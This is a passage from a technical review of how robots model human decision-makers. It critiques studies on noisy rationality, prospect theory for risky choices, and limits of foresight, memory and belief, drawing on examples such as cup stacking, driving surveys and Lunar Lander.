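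People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, which left little for a fitted β to improve. Fitting β helped most when the robot chose what to ask for. But the study computed its error bars as if the 35 trials were independent, even though each person supplied five of them. If the significance tests did the same, the p-values are probably too small. The study also didn't test emergency stops with people.

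Each person's β came from the same grid and controls, so the result supports carrying an estimate over to new rewards in a familiar task. It doesn't show that the estimate would hold for a new task or interface.

### Rationality with an unfamiliar partner

A robot that has just met someone has no calibration data for them, so it might start from an average over other people. Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (*Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*, 2022) took this approach for ad hoc teamwork, in which partners work together without having agreed on a strategy. They reanalysed an online experiment in which 45 people each played on 16 small grid boards. Each participant took the role of a worker walking to a particular workstation, and a simulated partner had to work out which station it was and fetch the right tool.

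Hanina and colleagues estimated rationality for each square of each board as the share of moves from that square keeping the worker on a shortest path. People visited 399 of the 870 squares. The share was close to 1 in about 60% of the visited squares, between 0.5 and 0.9 in about 30%, and below 0.1 in about 10%. Most squares in the lowest group had a single visitor who made one poor move.

A single β for the whole board would hide this variation, but a separate β for each square is less reliable than the share of optimal moves it was calculated from. The researchers converted each share into a β with a formula that gives zero when the share is zero and an enormous value when it is one. A square with one visitor therefore counts as either completely random or practically perfect. The formula also gives a positive β when half the moves are optimal, even though choosing randomly between two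 moves would produce the same share.

The measure also doesn't account for helpfulness, so it counts a worker as irrational for stepping off the shortest path to show the partner where they are going. Because the estimates pool everyone's moves, they can't show whether the same people were careful on every board. But an earlier analysis of the experiment, which Hanina and colleagues cite, found that people moved less optimally when they had received more elaborate instructions.

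### Does a person's β carry over?

No robot study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the same person's β in two tasks, with two interfaces or under two time limits. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a pilot study, fitted a choice curve to each participant and found that the curves differed from person to person, but it covered only one task. The best evidence on transfer comes from psychology and economics studies without robots.

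In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022), 291 people aged 8 to 30 completed three computer-based learning tasks in one session. The average noise, 1/β, was 0.095 in a task with stable rules and 0.33 in one where the winning option switched without warning. Taken at face value, someone with those averages who has learned that one option is worth 0.2 more than another would choose it 89% of the time in the first task and 65% in the second. The fitted values differed more between tasks than between people. Some of the apparent noise in the second task was probably sensible, because a player whose winning option keeps switching has good reason to try the other one.

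Eckstein and colleagues found weak evidence that people who are less noisy than others in one task remain so in the next, even if the noise values themselves shift. After they allowed for age, noise in the stable task predicted noise in the other two with standardised coefficients of 0.28 and 0.19, but noise in those two tasks didn't predict each other (0.04). Fitting error doesn't fully explain these weak relationships, because simulated players with identical parameters in every task showed significantly stronger agreement than people did in two of the three pairings.

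The newest large study had similar results. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave 548 people five online decision tasks and retested 115 of them two weeks later. Most parameters were reasonably stable within a task over the two weeks. Across tasks, the strongest correlation between two β-like parameters was 0.23, or about 0.35 after correcting for measurement noise. Even at the higher figure, one task's β accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other's. A smaller study, *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood*, found a correlation of 0.47 between two learning tasks for sensitivity to positive feedback, but the corresponding correlation for negative feedback in the second task was −0.30.

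Transfer from the laboratory to ordinary life may be worse. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,055 shoppers' supermarket records with their choices in an investment task. It measured how closely each person's choices fit some stable set of preferences, which is related to β but not the same. Scores from the two settings were uncorrelated, although scores from different experimental tasks were moderately correlated in a separate group of 302 people. Monthly purchases of meat and vegetables are only a rough measure of decision-making, which may partly explain the lack of correlation.

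Time pressure has a clearer effect. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people online puzzles with eight possible answers and a limit of 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. The fitted β rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled. Hurried people fell back on the answers they tended to give anyway, rather than choosing at random. A formula that included those habits fitted significantly better than the standard one (average error 0.035 bits against 0.050). At the lamp table, a hurried person may therefore reach for the tray they use most often, whereas lowering β in the standard formula would predict an even split between the trays.

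Practice can change how people perform within an hour. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), people who operated a humanoid robot remotely roughly halved their completion time for the main task over one session. Of the 32 operators, 27 were new to this kind of control. The study didn't fit β, but an estimate from the first few minutes would probably have been out of date by the end. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the noisily rational rule does not itself model learning. A model of a person who doesn't yet know what the options are worth needs a changing estimate of the rewards, or a β that grows over time.

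Interfaces have received less attention. *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) says that the choice of interface affects the quality of demonstrations, but that there is limited systematic evidence on how interfaces interact with different tasks. The seven people in the study by Ghosal and colleagues were much noisier when using the sliding controls than when comparing paths, but the two conditions also differed in the type of feedback and the time pressure.

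The robot's own behaviour also matters. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a physical robot arm as it placed shapes in matching holes, and to push it back on course when necessary. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the rest. People supervising the less competent robot were more likely to withhold corrections it needed, while those supervising the more competent one were more likely to make needless corrections. A single β can't describe this, because the two groups erred in opposite directions. But each participant saw only one version of the robot, so the study doesn't show how much an individual's behaviour would change between versions.

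A robot designer should therefore measure β with the task, interface and time limits the robot will face, or prefer a low value if that isn't possible. Either way, the robot should update β as it observes the person. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner, 2023) argues more generally against assuming a constant level of noise, because feedback depends on the person and the setting and changes during an interaction.

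In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to language models by giving every answer its own β. A second language model estimates how likely the answer is to reflect a known bias, and β falls as that likelihood rises. The trained models preferred biased responses less often, even when three quarters of the training labels favoured them. But the labels were simulated, and the method depends on the second model detecting the bias. A low β also reduces the influence of a suspect answer without correcting it.

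## Choices under risk

In the examples so far, each option had a single known reward, but people often have to choose without knowing what will follow. The noisily rational model then usually scores an option by its expected reward, which is the average of its possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble has an expected reward of $104, but people tend to take the sure $100.

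No value of β can reproduce that tendency. The model gives the sure $100 a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4β)), which is 0.5 at β = 0 and falls as β rises. If 70 out of 100 people take the sure money, the best-fitting value is therefore β = 0. For any two options, noise around expected reward can make the worse one at most as popular as the better one.

The poor fit also leads to wrong predictions about other choices. A robot that reuses β = 0 for a choice between $10 and $100 will predict that half of people take the $10. A negative β would fit the original choice, but it would imply that most people prefer $10 to $100.

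### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed a model of risky choice called cumulative prospect theory, which changes both ingredients of expected reward. It replaces each reward x with a subjective value, measured from a reference point such as what the person already has:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^η for losses (x < 0)

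When α and η are below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. When λ is above 1, a loss matters more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. For a gain with probability p, the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and losses use the same formula with a separate parameter, δ, in place of γ. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates were 0.88 for both α and η, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these values, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less:

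| Actual probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.85 |

"Cumulative" refers to how the theory weights the outcomes of an option that has several. The best gain has weight w(p), where p is its probability. The weight of each lesser gain is the increase in w when its probability is added to the total probability of the better gains. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome.

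In the example, the sure $100 has a subjective value of 100^0.88, or about 58, and the gamble has a value of 0.61 × 130^0.88, or about 44. Kwon and colleagues put these values into the Boltzmann formula in place of expected rewards, which makes the sure money the more likely choice at any β above zero. This model adds five parameters, and the robot also has to know the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

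### The driving survey

Kwon and colleagues first compared the two models in an online survey of 30 people, with no robot or driving simulator. Participants imagined approaching a yellow light on their way to return a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fee for returning the car late. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Kwon and colleagues treat accelerating as the better choice at 5% and stopping as the better choice at 95%, which implies a late fee between $25 and $475.

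The survey also varied what people knew and how long they had to answer. Some questions gave the probability, others described what had happened to earlier cars (for example, the light had turned red for 19 out of 380), and others gave no figure. People had eight seconds for some questions and unlimited time for the rest. Everyone answered the timed questions first, so any effect of time pressure can't be separated from the effect of practice.

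Most people stopped in every condition. Kwon and colleagues report that 55% to 80% stopped in the eight conditions that gave information about the probability of a red light. Stopping made sense when the light turned red 95% of the time, but at 5% it was the more expensive choice on average.

The researchers fitted both models to these shares and measured the remaining error as the logarithm of the KL divergence, where lower is better. The risk-aware model, which used prospect theory, averaged −5.7 (a divergence of about 0.003), and the noisily rational model averaged −3.3 (about 0.037). The risk-aware model's advantage came from the 5% light. At 95% the models did not differ significantly (p = 0.67), as expected, because β alone can match any share above one half for the better option.

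Prospect theory can explain why people stop at the 5% light, because it assumes they give too much weight to a small chance of a ticket. But with the 1992 parameters, it predicts this only if the late fee is low. If drivers count both the ticket and the fee as losses, a 5% chance of losing $500 feels as bad as a sure loss of about $41, so the theory predicts that they will stop if the fee is $30 and accelerate if it is $60. Loss aversion doesn't affect this comparison, because λ multiplies both sides and cancels out.

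### The cup-stacking studies

In the second task, a person and a Fetch robot, which has an arm with seven joints, stacked five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower took more effort to build, but it never fell and earned 20 points. The unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time. A collapsed tower earned nothing, according to the Stanford AI Lab.

Kwon and colleagues first described the task online to 50 people, who saw the points and watched videos of both towers. All five videos of the stable tower ended in success, as did one of the five videos of the unstable tower. Of the participants, 84% chose the stable tower. The risk-aware model fitted this share more closely than the noisily rational model, with a log divergence of −8.7 against −1.3.

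Ten other people then built towers with the physical robot. Each person did five practice trials with the robot using the noisily rational model and five with it using the risk-aware model, then one measured trial with each. People built the stable tower in 75% of the measured trials. The noisily rational model predicted that they would build the unstable tower, so the robot using it often reached for a cup the person wanted and had to change its plan.

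Teams finished faster with the risk-aware robot (p ≈ 0.02). Its arm also travelled a shorter distance, which Kwon and colleagues used as an indicator of safety because clashes with the person made the arm move farther. They report this difference as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic (t = 2.24 with 9 degrees of freedom) gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.052. Participants rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient and tended to prefer working with it, though this preference was just short of significant. Ratings of enjoyment and of how well the robot understood and predicted them did not differ significantly.

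These results show that predicting the right tower helps the team, but they don't establish prospect theory as the best way to predict it. A robot programmed to assume that most people build the stable tower would have reached for the same cups.

### An error worth one point

The unstable tower has an expected reward of 0.2 × 105 = 21 points, and the stable tower guarantees 20. People who chose the stable tower therefore gave up only one point on average to avoid the risk.

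Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters gets this choice wrong:

- **Unstable tower:** 0.261 × 105^0.88 = 15.7
- **Stable tower:** 20^0.88 = 14.0

The two parts of the theory have opposite effects here. The curved value function makes 105 points feel like less than 5.25 times 20 points, which favours the stable tower. But the weighting function treats the 20% chance of success as 26%, which favours the unstable tower, and this effect is larger. Without the weighting, the unstable tower would score 12.0, less than the stable one. In the earlier choice between $100 and $130, both parts favoured the sure money, because the weighting function underweights an 80% chance.

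The risk-aware model succeeded on the cup-stacking task because Kwon and colleagues fitted its parameters to that task. If γ stays at 0.61, α has to fall below about 0.81 for the stable tower to have the higher value in the model. If people weigh probabilities correctly, any α below 0.97 is enough.

A simpler explanation that also fits is that people dislike seeing a tower collapse. If they dislike it as much as losing 1.5 points, the unstable tower is worth 21 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 19.8 points, and choosing the stable one is no longer a mistake. A noisily rational model with this feature in its reward function could match the 84% exactly. The cup data can't distinguish a distorted view of risk from a reward the researchers left out, but the two would predict different behavior elsewhere. If the prize shrinks, people who undervalue large prizes should become less cautious, while people who dislike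 collapses should stay just as cautious, even when the tower is worth nothing.

### Do the fitted models carry over?

In both the driving survey and the online cup study, Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the same choice shares they had used to fit it. The cup data consist of a single number, the 84% who chose the stable tower. Three parameters (α, γ and β) affect the risk-aware model's prediction for this task, so it can match that number almost perfectly. Its log divergence of −8.7 corresponds to an error of less than one percentage point. The noisily rational model can at best predict an even split, which would score −1.37, very close to the reported −1.3. The comparison confirms the structural limit described above, but it doesn't test whether prospect theory predicts choices outside the data used to fit it.

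Kwon and colleagues drew 30 samples of each model's parameters, and the degrees of freedom suggest that their significance tests compared these samples instead of people. For example, the test for the online cup study has 29 degrees of freedom, although 50 people took part. Such a test can show that one model fits the observed share better, but we can learn little from its p-value about how either model would do with new participants.

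In a follow-up with simulated drivers, Kwon and colleagues kept the light's probability at 95% and varied the share of drivers who accelerated. The risk-aware model showed the same flexibility, fitting both cautious and reckless drivers. Because it can fit either, it needs to be tested on new choices before a robot relies on it.

The only such evidence in the study is in an appendix, where 17 people played two maze games. Each maze had two possible sets of rewards, with probabilities of 95% and 5%, and players had two minutes to choose a path. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's choices in one maze and tested them on the other. The risk-aware model predicted the new paths significantly better (p < 0.05).

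Two choices from the mazes show why:

| Options | Expected rewards | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance of 25, or a sure 2 | 1.25 and 2 | 12 of 17 took the gamble |
| 1.6 with a 5% risk of ending up at −8.4, or 0.9 with a 5% chance of 1 | 1.10 and 0.91 | 15 of 17 took the safer option |

At least 10 people must have made both choices, seeking risk in one and avoiding it in the other. Overweighting small probabilities can explain this combination, but a preference for safety can't. The 1992 parameters predict the majority choice in both cases without refitting. This is the best support for prospect theory in the study, although it comes from 17 people and two similar mazes, with no robot involved.

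The driving survey by Kwon and colleagues also shows when a robot needs a model of risk. On questions where the expected rewards were far apart, people chose the better option in 93% of trials. A β fitted at the 5% light would be zero, which predicts that they would do so only 50% of the time. A β fitted to the easy questions would predict that a slight majority would accelerate at the 5% light, where most people stopped. A single β therefore can't fit both kinds of question, even though the people and the scenario are the same. Expected reward seems to be an adequate guide when one option is clearly better. When the options are close, small distortions or missing features can reverse the majority, so a robot designer would benefit from collecting choices from the task itself.

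### Choosing a path through a crowded shop

*Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (Suresh, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used an online survey of 82 people, most of them engineers, to compare models of risk. Participants imagined picking up groceries for a delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could take a 5-minute route past two or three sick people, a 20-minute route past at most one, or a 10-minute route in between. The nine versions of the task differed in how ill the sick people were and how likely they were to cough on the shopper.

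Suresh and colleagues conclude that prospect theory describes people's choices better than two other models, one that minimises expected risk and one (conditional value at risk) that concentrates on the worst outcomes. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average deviation from people's choices was 0.2 for prospect theory, 0.3 for conditional value at risk and 0.4 for expected risk.

The researchers compared each person's choices with three patterns: minimising expected risk, avoiding risk, and being insensitive to risk. Prospect theory can produce all three, so its score for each person was the smallest of the three deviations, which guaranteed that it couldn't lose the comparison. The risk-insensitive pattern, which only prospect theory could produce, had a deviation of about 0.3 on its own, no better than the risk-averse pattern. The survey shows that people differ in their attitudes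 to risk, but not that prospect theory could predict any one person's next choice.

Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about how much they enjoy taking risks. Their answers were unrelated to the paths they preferred (p = 0.94), so a robot could not have used the questionnaire to predict those preferences.

### Risk in physical contact with a robot

*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the pilot study from December 2025, tested ten people holding a robot's handle. The robot would either help them push the handle forward to a target or shove it to the left. A screen showed the probability of a shove, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Before each movement, participants could relax or brace by pushing to the right. Bracing took effort because the researchers had set the shove to 80% of the force each person could comfortably sustain. Participants then had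 half a second to reach the target.

Five participants braced almost regardless of how likely a shove was, and the other five braced more often as a shove became more likely. A single average model would describe neither group well. One of the consistent bracers said, "I trust myself more than the robot". Another cared only about succeeding and didn't mind the effort. These explanations concern what the person believes about the robot and how much the person minds effort, and a model can include both without distorting any probabilities.

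The researchers fitted prospect theory and an ordinary logistic regression to each participant's choices, and the two models produced similar curves. The prospect-theory model had four parameters, fitted to data at five probability levels. Changing the starting values of the fitting procedure greatly changed the estimates of how people weighed probabilities, and for six of the ten participants, one of the weighting parameters was estimated at the lowest value the researchers allowed. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't establish prospect theory as the best model.

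The participants who adjusted their behaviour tended to brace in fewer than 10% of trials when the chance of a shove was 10%, and more than half of them braced in over 90% of trials when it was 90%. The paper interprets this as a distorted perception of probability that broadly agrees with prospect theory. However, prospect theory usually describes the reverse pattern, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

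The data can be explained without assuming that people distort probabilities. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth −1 and bracing costs 1. If bracing always works, it is worth 2p − 1 more than relaxing, where p is the probability of a shove. A noisily rational person with β = 5 who perceives p correctly will brace 2% of the time when p is 10% and 98% of the time when p is 90%. People trying to do well have no reason to brace at the same rate as shoves occur, so a difference between the two rates doesn't show that they misjudge the odds.

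### When the robot gets a person's attitude to risk wrong

*Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) tests a robot that infers its partner's attitude to risk as they interact. With simulated partners, it coordinated better than a robot that assumed a rational partner. But the simulated partners followed prospect theory, the same theory the robot used to interpret them.

Smith and Zhang also tested people, in a study summarised in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They analysed data from 38 people who each played seven games, pursuing a target with a robot partner. The robot's strategy assumed either a cautious or a risk-seeking person, and the researchers paired some participants with the right strategy and others with the wrong one. Wrong pairings led to lower rewards, fewer completed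 games and lower trust. When the robot had the wrong strategy, teams with a cautious person took more risks and teams with a risk-seeking person took fewer.

The experimenters induced these attitudes by telling some people to expect large, likely penalties and others to expect small, unlikely ones. They excluded eight people who didn't behave as intended. The two groups therefore had different beliefs about the game, but may have had the same attitude to risk. The study also compared a correct risk model with an opposite one. It shows that confidently using the wrong risk model leads to worse results, but not that modelling risk works better than a plain noisily rational model.

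Simulations suggest that prospect theory's extra parameters can make a preference learner perform worse when people don't follow the theory. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), simulated people compared robot movements through a crowd, where collisions were rare but serious. A learner that assumed prospect theory had lower regret than one that assumed expected reward when the simulated people followed prospect theory, but it did worse when they cared only about expected reward. Tung and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

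A robot can also change the attitude to risk that it is trying to model. In *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams* (Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio, 2026), people played a game in which they inflated a balloon to earn more but risked bursting it. They took more risks when they played with or against NAO, a small humanoid robot, than when they played alone. Those who competed against the robot burst fewer balloons and scored higher than those who collaborated with it.

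A robot's advice can also change how much risk people take. In *Robots to the rescue* (2025), 172 people played a similar balloon game alone, with a robot that encouraged risk, or with one that discouraged it. The discouraging robot made people pump less, so they earned less money. The encouraging robot made no significant difference. An estimate of someone's attitude to risk from a task they did alone may therefore be wrong once a robot joins in, and even an estimate corrected for the robot's presence may be wrong if the robot starts giving advice.

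## Limited foresight, limited memory and false beliefs

People can choose badly even when they know what they want and no gamble is involved. They may stop planning too soon, forget what they saw a minute ago, or misjudge how a machine will respond. Planners based on bounded rationality model the person as having a specific limit and choosing as well as that limit allows, rather than treating such errors as noise.

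Suppose a person drives a powered cart through a warehouse to collect a parcel. They can take the aisle or the yard, each of which has three legs. The aisle's legs take 1, 1 and 8 minutes, and the last includes a wait at a slow gate. The yard's legs take 3, 2 and 2 minutes. The routes then join at a notice that says whether the parcel is in the east or the west bay, and a minute later the lane forks towards the two bays. A driver with no limits on foresight or memory takes the yard, which saves three minutes, reads the notice and turns into the correct bay.

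Each limit changes this trip in a different way:

| Limit | What the driver does | What would change the path |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only two legs ahead | Takes the aisle and waits at the gate | Moving the gate to the second leg |
| Forgets the notice | Turns back at the fork to read it again | A second notice at the fork |
| Believes the cart stops instantly | Overshoots the turning and has to reverse | Practice, or a cart with better brakes |

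The short-sighted driver compares 2 minutes in the aisle with 5 in the yard. If each minute reduces the reward by one unit and β is 1, this driver takes the aisle 95% of the time. A noisily rational model with full foresight uses 10 minutes for the aisle and 7 for the yard, so it predicts the aisle only 5% of the time. Lowering β can raise that prediction to 50% but no higher.

The forgetful driver may be acting sensibly. Going back to the notice takes 2 minutes, whereas guessing loses an average of 3 if, say, half the guesses are wrong and each wrong guess loses 6. The third driver also acts sensibly, given the cart they think they are driving. A robot that has identified which limit applies can predict what will happen when someone moves the gate or replaces the cart, but a robot that has only measured the error rate cannot.

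### A mixture of planning depths

The most detailed recent test of limited foresight used two computer games and no robot. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate model to each of 52 people who steered a figure across busy roads within 30 seconds, and to each of 47 people who overtook other cars on a simulated three-lane highway.

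They started from a standard form of IRL that trains a reward function and a policy against each other. The policy learns to earn as much reward as it can, and the method then adjusts the reward function so that the person's real actions score higher than the policy's. This assumes that people take the whole future into account. Kim and colleagues replaced the single policy with four, which share one reward function but have different planning depths. A policy with depth h values an action by

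r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + later value

Here r₀ is the reward from the next step, γ is a discount factor (0.99) that makes later rewards count slightly less, and the last term is a learned estimate of the rewards after step h. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for road crossing, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for the highway.

Another network, the router, takes the current situation as input and gives each depth a weight. The model's prediction is the weighted average of the four policies. For example, suppose a shallow policy has a weight of 0.7 and assigns a probability of 0.9 to stepping into the road, while a deep policy has a weight of 0.3 and assigns a probability of 0.2. The predicted probability of a step is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

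Other models of short-sightedness keep an unlimited horizon and reduce the discount factor γ, but Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor can reproduce a cut-off horizon. In the warehouse example, a driver with unlimited foresight and γ = 0.6 per leg takes the aisle, as does the driver who looks two legs ahead. If the last leg of the aisle grows from 8 to 10 minutes, the discounting driver switches to the yard, but the other driver still takes the aisle because the delay is beyond their horizon.

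Kim and colleagues tested the models on 8 of the 40 road maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios, which they had left out of the fitting. The table gives each model's accuracy (also called top-1 accuracy) at predicting people's actions from moment to moment:

| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, full foresight | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
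| Mixture of depths, varying with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Behaviour cloning, which learns to predict a person's next action directly from the situation, beat every explicit model on both tasks. On the highway task, however, participants left the controls alone about 79% of the time, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would have matched behaviour cloning's accuracy and beaten the mixture's.

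However, the mixture gave people's actual actions an average log probability of −1.58 for road crossing and −1.51 for the highway, only slightly better than the −1.61 from guessing evenly among the five available actions. Behaviour cloning scored −0.95 and −0.62. The standard model scored −15.7 and −4.4, because it often gave almost no chance to things people did. Varying foresight therefore made the model much less overconfident, but its probabilities would be of little help to a robot that needs to know how likely a person is to step into its path.

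When each model played the game on its own, the mixture matched the participants slightly better than behaviour cloning did. Its success rate in road crossing differed from theirs by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for behaviour cloning. On the highway, its crash rate was off by 17 points and behaviour cloning's by 26. Foresight doesn't explain the better crash rate, since the standard model was off by only 16.

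### How much of the gain comes from foresight

The mixture had other advantages over standard IRL besides limited foresight. Kim and colleagues fitted the router directly to people's actions, as in behaviour cloning, and a weighted average of several policies is less likely than a single policy to assign a high probability to the wrong action. In one highway training run, the best single depth had an accuracy of 0.651. Mixing all four depths with equal weights raised this to 0.688, fitting one fixed set of weights to each person raised it to 0.694, and letting the weights depend on the situation raised it to 0.720. Only the last gain, of 2.6 percentage points, bears on whether foresight varies.

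In the same run, the actions of 40 of the 47 drivers were more probable under the varying weights than under the fixed ones. But a person's weights could also vary because the four policies have different driving styles, some of which suit certain situations better. On the highway, the deeper policies braked and changed lanes more often, so a driver who brakes behind a slow car will appear to be planning further ahead, whether or not they are.

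The depths are also less distinct than they sound, because every policy includes an estimate of later value. Kim and colleagues show that if these estimates were exact, an action would have the same value at all four depths. In practice, the policies differ because the estimates come from limited experience. They therefore call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight, and propose testing it by putting the same person under time pressure.

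Questionnaires offer weak independent evidence. People whose inferred depth varied less reported more anxiety (correlation −0.30, p = 0.03), but this relationship was no longer significant after controlling for game scores. On the highway, more impulsive people shifted further towards deep policies when a car was close ahead (correlation 0.42 after controlling for scores, p = 0.003). In road crossing, the corresponding correlation was −0.25 and not significant.

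The held-out episodes used new maps and traffic, but the people and the games were the same. Kim and colleagues didn't use a model fitted to road crossing to predict highway driving, or apply a learned reward function after changing how the vehicles moved. The results therefore show that limited foresight improves one kind of explicit model within a familiar task, but not whether a person's wants and limits carry over to a new task.

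### Inferring how fast someone forgets

A planner with limited foresight still has accurate information about the present. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski instead modeled users with limited memory but otherwise intact planning. All the users were simulated.

Each user had to look at an object in a side room, then walk down a hallway and turn towards the matching object at the end. At every step, each stored sighting of the object had a probability θ of being erased. The user inferred where the goal probably was from the remaining memories, then chose well given that belief. A sighting survives n steps with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, so at θ = 0.4 it has a 36% chance of lasting two steps. With three sightings of the same age, the chance that at least one lasts two steps is 74%.

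The simulated users learned to allow for this:

- **θ = 0:** The user glanced at the object once and went straight to the correct end.
- **θ = 0.4:** The user stayed to collect several sightings before leaving.
- **θ = 0.7:** The user set off, forgot, and went back to check.
- **θ = 1:** The user skipped the side room and guessed.

For these users, the extra looks and the return trip were the best available response to a poor memory, but a noisily rational model would treat them as mistakes. The memory-based explanation, however, assumes that people know how forgetful they are. Someone who overestimates their memory would glance once, leave, and turn the wrong way or have to come back.

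Zhu and colleagues then inferred the forgetting rate, θ, from behaviour. Their program keeps a set of candidate rates and, for each one, simulates many versions of what the user might still remember. Whenever the user moves, it gives more weight to the rates under which that move was likely. The average error in θ had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. Rates of 0.4 and 0.6 were hard to tell apart at first because they often led to the same moves.

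An assistant used these estimates to decide how to help. It usually didn't intervene when users had good memories. It gave moderately forgetful users more help, often by reminding them of what they had seen. It told the most forgetful users which way to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

This accuracy depends on favourable conditions. The program was given the layout, the users' goal and the exact rule by which they forgot, and had to estimate only one number. Real people forget in less regular ways, and a person who doubles back in a warehouse may have remembered another errand. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

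### Inferring what someone believes about the controls

A person can also remember everything, plan far ahead and still fail because the machine doesn't work as they think. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models such a person as noisily rational given their beliefs about how the world works. The model computes the value of each action from the outcome the person expects, while the actual outcome depends on how the machine really works.

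To recover those expectations, Reddy and colleagues watch the person attempt tasks whose rewards are known, and search for the imagined physics that makes the person's actions most probable. One task isn't enough, because if the cart driver always heads for the east bay, a belief that every lever leads there would explain anything they do. With several destinations, a single set of beliefs has to account for all the attempts.

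In one simulation, the user moved a point to a target with arrow keys. The keys changed the point's acceleration, but the user believed that they set its speed and that it had no inertia, so the point swung back and forth around the target or flew off the screen. The method recovered this false belief. Reddy and colleagues chose the example because people tend to underestimate inertia.

Twelve real people also played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied from person to person. The physics that best explained their unassisted play was slower than the game's actual physics. Players seemed to underestimate gravity, and they often crashed into the ground.

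The assistance used the player's imagined physics to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then fired whichever thruster would bring the real craft closest to that. It didn't need to know where the player wanted to land. The warehouse equivalent would be a cart that brakes when the driver releases the lever at the turning, because the driver expects it to stop there.

With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The model also seemed to apply to new players, since the assistance for each participant relied on data from earlier participants. Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each participant's own play and checked that it matched the one they had used.

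These results are good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence about what players believe. A player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Unassisted players made 18 control changes a minute, compared with 84 when assisted. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably help anyone. Reddy and colleagues compared it only with no assistance, so their results can't distinguish the benefit of correcting a false belief from the benefit of making the game easier.

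The distinction would matter if the context changed, because practice or an explanation might correct a false belief about gravity but would help less with slow reactions. The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which is more plausible for someone who has already practised and still finds the machine hard to control. Assistance based on a beginner's first few attempts could soon be correcting errors the beginner no longer makes.

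### Why one fixed limit can be the wrong model

A robot that has identified the right kind of limit can still predict badly if it assumes that the limit never changes. Suppose the cart driver looks all three legs ahead when the warehouse is quiet, but only two when forklifts are about. With β = 1, the driver takes the aisle on 5% of quiet trips and 95% of busy ones, or 50% of all trips if half are busy. A robot that fits a single planning depth to all the trips will estimate β as zero, whichever of the two depths it assumes. It will then predict a 50% chance of the aisle on every trip, although the driver is highly predictable once the robot knows how busy the warehouse is. A model with a single fixed limit is misspecified if foresight varies with the situation, and fitting the noise level hides the error by making the person's choices look random.

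A robot can't assume that danger affects people's foresight in the same way in every context. In the study by Kim and colleagues, being near a vehicle shifted the weights towards shallower policies in the road-crossing game but towards deeper ones in the highway game. The size of each driver's shift on the highway was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model. The depths also don't carry over between the games, since the deepest policy for road crossing looked 10 steps ahead and the shallowest for the highway looked 12.

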